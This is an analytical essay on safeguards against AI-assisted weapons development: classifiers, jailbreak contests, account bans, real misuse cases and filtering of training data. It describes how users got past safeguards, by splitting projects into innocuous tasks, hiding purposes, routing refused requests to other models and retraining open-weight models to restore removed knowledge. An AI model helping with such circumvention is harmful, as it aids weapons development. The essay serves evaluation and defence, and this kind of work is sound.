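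A further argument on her side comes from the industry. The nuclear security experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted thought an attacker's main obstacle was access to nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. They worried most about theft of material and sabotage of nuclear facilities. Planning either would involve questions about guards, buildings and computer systems, which may look nothing like questions about weapon design. The Forum also warned that nuclear knowledge that is harmful in isolation can be difficult to identify. A filter for weapons development may therefore cover the less likely route to an attack.

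Khlaaf, who examined nuclear regulation in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), makes a fair but minor objection to the word "safeguards". In nuclear regulation, the word refers to legal and technical measures, such as inspections to verify that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Anthropic uses it for any protection against misuse of its models.

Her other main objection was that AI companies want more data, and that the government, in its enthusiasm for AI, could give largely unregulated firms national security information they could not get elsewhere. For this project, the division of knowledge answers that objection well, because Anthropic could build the filter without learning how a warhead works. If officials had given the company classified examples to train on, the classifier might have been better and the objection much stronger.

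The reply does not cover what NNSA has planned since. The Department of Energy's *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* describes a request to AI developers, cloud providers and others for ideas on developing classified AI and preparing data to train it. One aim is to speed up nuclear weapons development. The Genesis Mission is the department's programme for combining its supercomputers and decades of experimental data with frontier AI. When Anthropic announced that it was joining, it listed the nuclear classifier among its earlier projects with the department. A project that kept secrets from a company can thus help build the trust that later brings the company closer to those secrets. Khlaaf worries about this path, and nothing in the filter's design prevents it.

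### What classification hides

Oliver Stephenson, an AI expert at the Federation of American Scientists, was more sympathetic to the project. He told Gault that the concerns deserve to be taken seriously, though the models of 2025 did not worry him much. He complained that classification hides so much that outsiders cannot judge what the filter achieves. He wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it had in mind, and he pointed out that secrecy requires a lot of trust in the people who decide what the filter looks for.

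NNSA's answer, in effect, is that its experts are the right people to trust. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in 2024 that the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated" to support such tests. That is hard to dispute, since no university or private laboratory can check a chatbot's answer against Restricted Data. But Stephenson had asked what the danger was, and the agency's competence doesn't settle that question. A highly competent agency can still worry about an unlikely scenario or overlook one that a critic would have spotted.

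The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote that secrecy makes it difficult for AI companies to work out how harm might happen, design tests and decide what level of risk is too high. For this reason, it kept weapons development out of its workshops, which focused on the security of nuclear sites and materials. As a result, the public discussion covers nuclear security, which the filter was not mainly built to address.

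Stephenson's objection therefore stands, although some of the secrecy is justified because answering it fully would mean publishing a threat model. But Anthropic could report the filter's performance without revealing anything about warheads. It could publish the share of conversations it monitors, the number it flags, and the proportion of flagged conversations that turn out to be harmless.

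## Weapons requests to ChatGPT and Claude, and the safeguards they met

The nuclear classifier covers one kind of weapon. Public chatbots have a longer series of safeguards for questions about poisons, pathogens or missiles, and most of these don't require government secrets. In 2025 and 2026, real users tested these safeguards at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Anthropic.

### What happens to a dangerous request

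The first safeguard is the model's own training to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this training changes a model's behaviour but not its underlying abilities. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that when the company tried 10,000 machine-written attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without further protection, the model refused only 14%. These included many of the most effective attacks known at the time, so a direct request for weapons information would probably have succeeded much less often.

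The next safeguards are classifiers, which can read the user's message and stop a request before the chatbot starts to write, or read the answer and cut it off midway. OpenAI's version for biology has two stages. A fast model that uses little compute checks whether the conversation is about biology, and a slower one examines only the conversations that are.

A company can also pass a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described safeguards that do this with some requests. An innocent user whose request is flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, but how well this protects against harmful requests depends on how little the weaker model can help with them.

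Account bans are slower. Staff or automated systems review stored conversations, including several from the same account, and close the account if they find a serious violation. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this review can reveal someone who gathers information piece by piece, even if no single message sets off a filter. A banned user may still open another account.

Reporting a user to the police can stop the person as well as the account. It is also the most serious action a company can take against an innocent user, so companies have to decide how much evidence they need before reporting someone.

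To give verified researchers wider access, the company checks who they are and what they are working on, then answers questions it would refuse from an unverified user. The Forum classed these identity checks as experimental and warned that they put off legitimate users, raise privacy concerns and can fail when someone uses a stolen identity.

Anthropic also lists a bounty programme, threat investigations and rapid response among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It uses these to find and fix weaknesses in its other safeguards.

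### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best-documented of these safeguards is a set of filters that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company builds them. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filter should allow and block. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then writes questions for every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and disguises some as known kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic adds a large collection of harmless questions so that the filter also learns what to let through.

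If a new danger appears, Anthropic's staff can change the list and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting them by hand. But a model that Anthropic never trained to refuse writes the examples, so they can include answers that the public version of Claude would withhold. The company has to guard the training set as carefully as its experts' threat models and answer keys.

The first generation used two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for Claude's answer. The answer classifier gave a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stopped the answer once the score passed a set limit.

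Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so an occasional success is of limited use. In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though some extracted harmful information. One apparent success came from a fault in how Anthropic had installed the filter. The prototype filter also refused so many harmless questions that the company could not have used it in its products.

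Anthropic then tested an improved version of the filter on the 10,000 machine-written attacks. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, or about 440 attacks. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. Running the filter increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

Anthropic next invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The filter held for five days, but in the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal. The company pointed out that the contest was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker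 would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week. But a real attacker has more than a week and would not report a success.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented the successor. It judges the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. It also saves money by checking most conversations only once. As Claude writes, a small calculation called a probe uses the model's internal numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Claude produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial, the system passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a separate language model, and then combined the two scores. The combination works better than either classifier alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

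| | First generation (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Question and answer separately | Question and answer together |
| Machine-written attacks that succeeded | 4.4%, against 86% with no filter | No figure for the same test |
| Universal jailbreaks | None in the first test, one in the public contest | None in about 1,700 hours |
| Refusals in normal use | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of all requests |
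| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The reduction in computation is large enough to matter for any company deciding whether to filter every conversation. The other improvements are less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in the successor in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for a system of the older design. If the two were equally strong, testers would still have found at most one in the successor about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

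Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries and describes it as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues counted every request the system would have refused, including harmful ones, so the rate for harmless requests is 0.05% or lower. The 87% drop is relative to the 0.38% figure from 2025. When the team measured the older design again for the new paper, it refused 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third.

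Anthropic ran or commissioned all these tests, but outside testers have also obtained answers from leading chatbots that experts judged both dangerous and usable. Klempner (2026) reported these results in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, drawing on work at Alice, a company that sells AI safety services.

### The questions about poisons and biological weapons

OpenAI had expected requests of this kind. In June 2025 it warned that, without precautions, its models would soon be able to help people with little scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons, and said it was increasing its safety testing (Fortune, 2025). Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was more worried about people reproducing threats that experts already know well than about new threats. In July OpenAI gave a similar warning about ChatGPT Agent, a feature that carries out tasks for the user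 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). It also internally rated GPT-5, its next major model, as high-risk.

A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Its sources included current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Pearl's (2026) summary, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dates them to the period since that summer. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Some were step-by-step guides that, according to employees, a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not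 tell the police.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, and that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible real-world dangers. It also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

Most of the safeguards described above already existed that summer. OpenAI trained its models to refuse, banned accounts and had a policy on contacting the police. The two-stage biology filter appears in OpenAI documents from 2025 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, though it may not have covered every model available in ChatGPT. The filter may also explain part of the failure, because if its first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology, a question about a chemical poison could pass without closer review.

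It is less clear what safeguards OpenAI added afterwards. Pearl's account of the company's reply does not mention any new ones. OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that other developers, which it did not name, had taken steps similar to its own restrictions on advanced biology.

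The episode shows that the safeguards that act before an answer appears failed at least some of the time, while those that act afterwards found the users. Hundreds of people asked, but the published accounts do not include how many got a dangerous answer, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT failed rarely or most of the time.

The answers may also have added little to the information already available. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. Klempner replies that readers can't learn from a manual why their attempt failed, but may be able to learn it from a leading model. Both could be right about different users, and trials that measure how much chatbots help people would test this better than a collection of alarming conversations.

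The decision not to call the police is defensible. Novelists, students, worried parents and people testing the chatbot all ask about poisons, so a company that reported everyone who asked would report many innocent people. It would also discourage users from asking what to do about an accidental poisoning.

But a ban on its own does little to stop the few users who intend harm. They lose one account with one company and keep whatever they have learned. OpenAI may then be the only organisation that knows what they were trying to do, in which case the police won't know to investigate. The public also can't judge whether OpenAI's idea of a credible danger is sensible. The company could help by publishing how many accounts it bans for weapons requests each year, how many of those cases it reports and who makes the decision.

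### The missile programme in Yemen

Anthropic has published more about what its users tried to do. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the cases concerned conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Yemeni group worked on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Anthropic said the group was in northern Yemen but did not name it. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the context points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia.

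The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. The group had several copies of Claude work at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Together, the copies produced software for steering and stabilising a vehicle in flight.

Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. Anthropic hasn't said which ones got through or what proportion did. The members concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so no single session showed the whole plan. They eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours they asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong.

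Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. It banned the group's accounts and shared information with government and industry partners. By then the group had built its own simulation software, which runs without Claude, so the ban could not undo all of the group's progress.

How much Claude contributed is uncertain, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. In all four of the cases that involved building or designing weapons, the users already had expertise and access to hardware. Claude seems to have replaced programmers the group would otherwise have had to find and pay. That is a real advantage for a militia, but it is different from teaching a beginner to build a missile. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, expects more such cases and comments in *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026) that AI makes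 expertise more widely available, which is good most of the time but not always.

The constitutional classifiers were tested on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results provide almost no evidence about this case. Anthropic's rules already prohibited weapons design, but the company only recently launched a new set of classifiers for explosives and weapons development, using what it had learned from these investigations. It has not published test results for the new classifiers comparable to those for the older ones.

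### The biological research cases

The same Anthropic publication describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. They used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that would affect how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's staff investigated further after the block because the application described civilian researchers but the work would take place at a military research institute.

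They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. Its developers knew their customers disliked Claude's refusals, and had routed sensitive requests to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks behind them, but the operator was back within days. The virus research also continued, and Claude later helped edit papers and other documents from it, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain.

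In another case, a scientist planned work on a form of bird flu that could infect mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of request, so the scientist exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is evidence for sending doubtful requests to a weaker model, but the judgement comes from the company that made the models, and next year's weakest model may be as capable as this year's strongest.

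The filters did not stop the other three projects. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filter let it through because the stated aim was to make a virus less harmful, although the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to make one more harmful. The last two projects involved venoms and toxins, which can become medicines or poisons. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, whereas these projects were expert research on new compounds. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region.

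Headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) are only partly right. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it found, but in three of the five biological cases Claude had already done much of what the user wanted.

None of the weapons or biology cases involved Claude Fable 5 or Anthropic's other most capable models. This could mean that their stricter safeguards work, or that people had little time to misuse the models, since Fable 5 came out in June and the period under review ended in August.

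### Dangerous topics and dangerous projects

The classifier detected the chikungunya application because its text included the dangerous part, which a filter can compare with a list of forbidden subjects. Much of the Yemeni group's work could not be detected this way, because the danger came from how the group meant to use it, and software that keeps a rocket stable has a lot in common with software that keeps a delivery drone stable.

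In one of the Russian cases, a procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers, write to them and prepare tender documents for goods probably going to the Russian government and defence industry. The work involved no weapons engineering, and Anthropic remarked that each request seemed mundane on its own. A filter that blocked requests for price quotations would also block legitimate buyers.

A case from Iran gives a rough measure of the difference, though it involved malicious software rather than weapons. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the same user broke the work into smaller tasks. Klempner argues that a model that refuses one stage of a harmful project but helps with the next has still complied in part. Klempner thinks the system should judge where the whole conversation is heading and whether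 a legitimate user would have any reason to go there.

A simple calculation shows why a company needs to see the whole project. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who want help with flight software is building a missile, and that missile builders are twice as likely as anyone else to make each of ten particular requests. A company that looks at each request separately would put the odds that its sender is building a missile at only one in 50,000. If the company can see that the same person made all ten, the odds double ten times, to about one in 100.

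In practice the evidence would build up more slowly. An engineering student who needs one of these programs is likely to need the others, so the later requests add less evidence than the first. And even if one in 100 people who fitted the pattern were building a missile, a company that banned them all would ban about 100 innocent people for each missile builder. Investigators can use this kind of automatic detection to decide where to look, but it can't replace them.

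Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations, and the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic concluded that it needs to retain some data to find misuse. The customers who most want these agreements, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons for them. Blocking a topic requires checking one conversation, but recognising a project requires storing what people write, linking their accounts and sometimes having staff read the results. Better protection against dangerous projects therefore means more surveillance of ordinary users.

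### Legitimate scientists and refused questions

A filter strict enough to block dangerous biology will also block some vaccine research. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that filters may block many legitimate scientific queries. OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would obstruct health researchers.

A weapons filter that refuses only 0.05% of all requests could still refuse scientists often, because people who use Claude to write emails will hardly ever trigger it. If biologists and chemists sent 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, the filter would refuse one in 20 of their requests. Cunningham and colleagues found a sign that scientists may be affected more: their probe flagged a larger number of harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. They did not report a refusal rate for scientists,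 which would be much more informative than the average.

The published rate also comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, under narrower restrictions than those on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards restrict a wide range of dual-use biology. It introduced them because, unlike with its 2025 models, it could not be confident that Fable 5 was too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Klempner, who wants stronger protection, calls the safeguards extremely strict and says they flag messages on most topics in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic apologised for one of Fable 5's guardrails and promised to change it, according to an earlier Gizmodo article that Pearl links to.

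Others think the companies still allow too much. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, wants the industry to block more of biology, according to a New York Times article on the MIT Media Lab's website. Esvelt argues that companies cannot fix dangers that no expert has warned them about. If he is right, a filter that covers only known dangers will always have gaps, and a broader one might close some of them before anyone identifies them. But the broader filter would also refuse many harmless questions that nobody could identify as harmless in advance.

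Refusals can also weaken safety. When Claude refused requests from scientists on the chikungunya platform, the platform sent the requests to a more permissive model. Legitimate researchers who meet too many refusals can also switch to such a model. Anthropic can no longer monitor users who leave, and the competitor they switch to may have no investigators.

Anthropic concluded from the five biological cases that the most advanced biological abilities are safe to offer only to users it has checked, with filters still in place for the most dangerous content. This approach, called trusted access, is the most promising way to refuse fewer legitimate scientists, because it lets a company check who the user is instead of guessing from the question.

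But the five cases also show how hard the check would be. The users were real scientists, and at least some of them worked at credible institutions with state funding, so a company that verified only their names and qualifications could have approved them. The company would also have to consider who runs the laboratory and who pays for the work, and even an honest applicant may not know the full answer. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic science or defence.

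## Leaving hazardous material out of training data

Developers can remove hazardous material from a language model's training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers call this pretraining data filtering. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text. Refusals, classifiers and account bans, by contrast, control a model that may already contain dangerous knowledge. Short of not using AI at all, filtering is the strictest answer to the critics, since no jailbreak can extract knowledge that a model does not have.

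### How a filter works

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried this method in 2025. First, a classifier scores every document for harmful CBRN information. The developer then removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest, because nobody can delete a document from a finished model. The developer then tests the hazardous and ordinary knowledge of both the new model and an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text, but also more useful chemistry and biology.

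The team compared several ways of scoring documents, from searching for the names of dangerous things to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each text. Sonnet did best on a set of test documents but was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used a much smaller model that did almost as well. When they added Sonnet as a second check, the filter stopped working, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspected the test documents were the problem, because a language model had written them and they may not resemble real training text. A developer therefore can't be sure how good a filter is without training a model on what it lets through, which is expensive.

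The best filter reduced a medium-sized model's score on questions from the WMDP benchmark from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The filter still left two-thirds of the hazardous knowledge that the test could detect, in a model that had little to begin with. Chen and colleagues left for later work the question of whether an attacker could restore the lost knowledge by training the model further.

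### The "Deep Ignorance" study

That question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. In the same month, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large test of it. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the full dataset and the others on filtered versions.

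The filter used a list of terms that a language model had extracted from the 24,453 biology documents that accompany the WMDP benchmark. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier could then examine the rest and return the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, so computing power is no great obstacle for a developer who is about to train a model anyway.

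The team found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the benchmark's biology questions. To measure the loss of knowledge more reliably, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second test. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles how a trained model processes hazardous topics.

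Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' scores in common sense, reading comprehension or academic subjects other than biology. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlap so much with the hazardous subject. The models may have lost knowledge that vaccine researchers use, and the study would not have detected it.

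The filtered models resisted further training much better than the others. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of training on hazardous text, where each step is one update to the weights. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the alternatives. Circuit breaking soon failed even when the researchers trained the model on harmless Wikipedia text, which did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge. The likely reason is that suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a little training can recover it, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

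Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this filter, even if it took ten thousand steps, would cost less than $100 in computing time. The attacker would also need some skill and a suitable collection of text. For their attacks, O'Brien and colleagues used the collection they had drawn their list of terms from. Anyone who builds a filter needs examples of what it should remove, and an attacker could use those examples to retrain the model.

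Filtering provided no protection when the user supplied the hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about biology papers, and gave the models each paper's abstract along with the question. The filtered models answered well because they could still use information in the prompt. A chatbot that can search the web could use hazardous text it finds there in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in such cases, since the user could have found and read the same page. This is persuasive when the user needs a single fact, but less so when a novice needs help understanding a paper or combining several.

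Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied text, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text. The team also tried teaching the models false biology in place of real biology, but this often raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

Later work suggests that filters can be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a paper could stay in the collection without its sensitive passages. This removed more of the target knowledge for the same loss elsewhere, and it worked better in larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and at 1.8 billion parameters their filter slowed learning of the subject as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power. They also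 noted that all filters of this kind find text *about* a subject, which isn't the same as text that gives a model a dangerous ability.

### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

An ability can survive the removal of the texts about it, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI found with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through the training text and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

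Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. The company's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The version with the security material scored 57.2 points higher than K3. Moonshot's removals lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain, so most of the improvement did not depend on the removed material. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That could hinder an attacker who has to exploit one particular flaw, but it would barely affect one with many possible targets.

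Filtering training data probably does little against a skill that rests on general ability. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same reading, testing and persistence whether the aim is to repair the program or break into it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that K3 trailed the best closed models more in keeping a long operation on course than in knowledge of cybersecurity. General training in programming can improve that ability too, so a developer who removed enough material to prevent hacking would probably also make the model worse at programming.

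Kimi K3.1 Pro is an imperfect test of filtering, however. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with further training, so it started with whatever K3 had learned from its pretraining text. The score might have fallen further if Moonshot had trained a model from scratch on filtered text, as in the biology studies.

There are also reasons to expect biology to be different from programming. A model can check whether its code works by running it, and millions of harmless programs teach most of the necessary skills. How a mutation changes a virus's behaviour depends on cells and bodies, and scientists mostly discover this by experiment and record it in a limited number of papers and datasets. A model trained without them has much less information to work with.

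But the difference is probably smaller than the published results suggest. The biology studies tested small models on facts, whereas Moonshot tested a model about 400 times as large as those in "Deep Ignorance" on whole tasks. A filtered model of Kimi's size might do better at biology than the small ones did, because it could infer some of the missing facts.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is less than promising a harmless model. By that standard, the removals worked. Moonshot says DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test, a score Kimi would have beaten if the material had not been removed. But the standard is relative, so whenever another company releases a stronger model, Moonshot can release a stronger one too.

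### Biological models that never saw dangerous viruses

Biological design models can't refuse requests, so their developers have relied on filtering more than chatbot developers have. The developers of Evo 2, which learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This made the model worse at predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. The developers of ESM3-open, which works with proteins, removed a large set of viral proteins. *Protein Set Transformer* cites a different approach used by the AlphaFold 3 web server, which accepts all users but does not make predictions for certain viral proteins.

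Evo 2 regained some of its lost ability when other researchers trained it on human viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), some of whom did that work, report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the model also improved on human viruses missing from the new data. But no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the lost ability came back.

Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training protein models on data with and without viruses, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering had more effect on the larger models. As size increased, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while the filtered models improved only 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

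The effect was uneven, though. At the largest model size, most of the loss in performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the filtered model was almost as good as the unfiltered one on the family that includes influenza. A filter can therefore lower the average score for viruses while barely changing the score for a particular virus that worries biosecurity experts. The researchers also warn that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and that nobody can yet convert such scores into a risk of harm.

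Training on the missing viruses restored nearly all the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computing time. Larger models cost more to restore. On one test, the cost rose between thirtyfold and eightyfold as model size increased twentyfold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. If that trend continued, restoring a model with 60 billion parameters would cost a few thousand dollars, which might deter a hobbyist but not a government or a well-funded group.

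### Grading biological data by hazard

Computing time is cheap, so an attacker most needs the data left out of training. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, which led to the first safety rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed a system of controls with five Biosecurity Data Levels. Jassi Pannu, who helped write the proposal, has complained that developers have to guess which biological data are dangerous.

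| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of who used what |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species and escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
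| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would run their programs there instead of downloading the data, and only checked results could leave. If they trained a model there on highly hazardous data, they could not take the weights out. Health researchers in England and Wales already work this way with patient records, though not to train large AI models.

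An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind every scientist in the country, not just those with government grants. Researchers would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The government would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because sharing data quickly can save lives then.

Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this approach. When they removed data on only some families of viruses, their model became worse mainly at those families. An attacker could not easily make up for missing data on a restricted virus by training the model on data about a freely available relative.

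The main weakness is that the levels would apply only to new data. Most of what an attacker would need to retrain today's protein models is already public, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not propose to withdraw it. Their plan would protect data from future experiments, especially measurements of what particular mutations do, because they expect such measurements to be more dangerous than genetic sequences alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how successful a virus will be, and that the levels would need revising if this became common. Other countries with major biological laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, because data published in one country is available in all of them.

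Other proposals apply similar grades to models and their answers. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots, divides biological content into material that a model should give to anyone, only to verified researchers, or to no one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends varying access to biological models according to what the user needs, from open weights to access for vetted researchers to closed services. A developer who adopted grades like these could also use them to decide, with less guesswork, what to filter from training data.

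### Open weights and the cost to defenders

Filtering matters most for open-weight models because few other safeguards remain effective once someone has downloaded the model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study, argues that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. CTC Sentinel (2026) describes a pilot test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on open-weight models altered to remove their refusals.

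The need to filter training data is growing as open models catch up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A hazardous ability that a company now guards with classifiers could therefore be available within a year in a downloadable model that has none.

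Filtering is easiest to undo in open-weight models, because users have the weights they need to retrain the model on the missing material. Users of a hosted chatbot can supply hazardous text but usually can't retrain the model on it, and the company has other safeguards, such as blocking the conversation. An open-weight model may have no safeguard other than filtering.

Outsiders also can't tell how well the filters in commercial models work. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data by 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Moonshot's comparison of its model with and without filtering is more informative than any of those statements. Other companies could publish similar comparisons without revealing anything hazardous.

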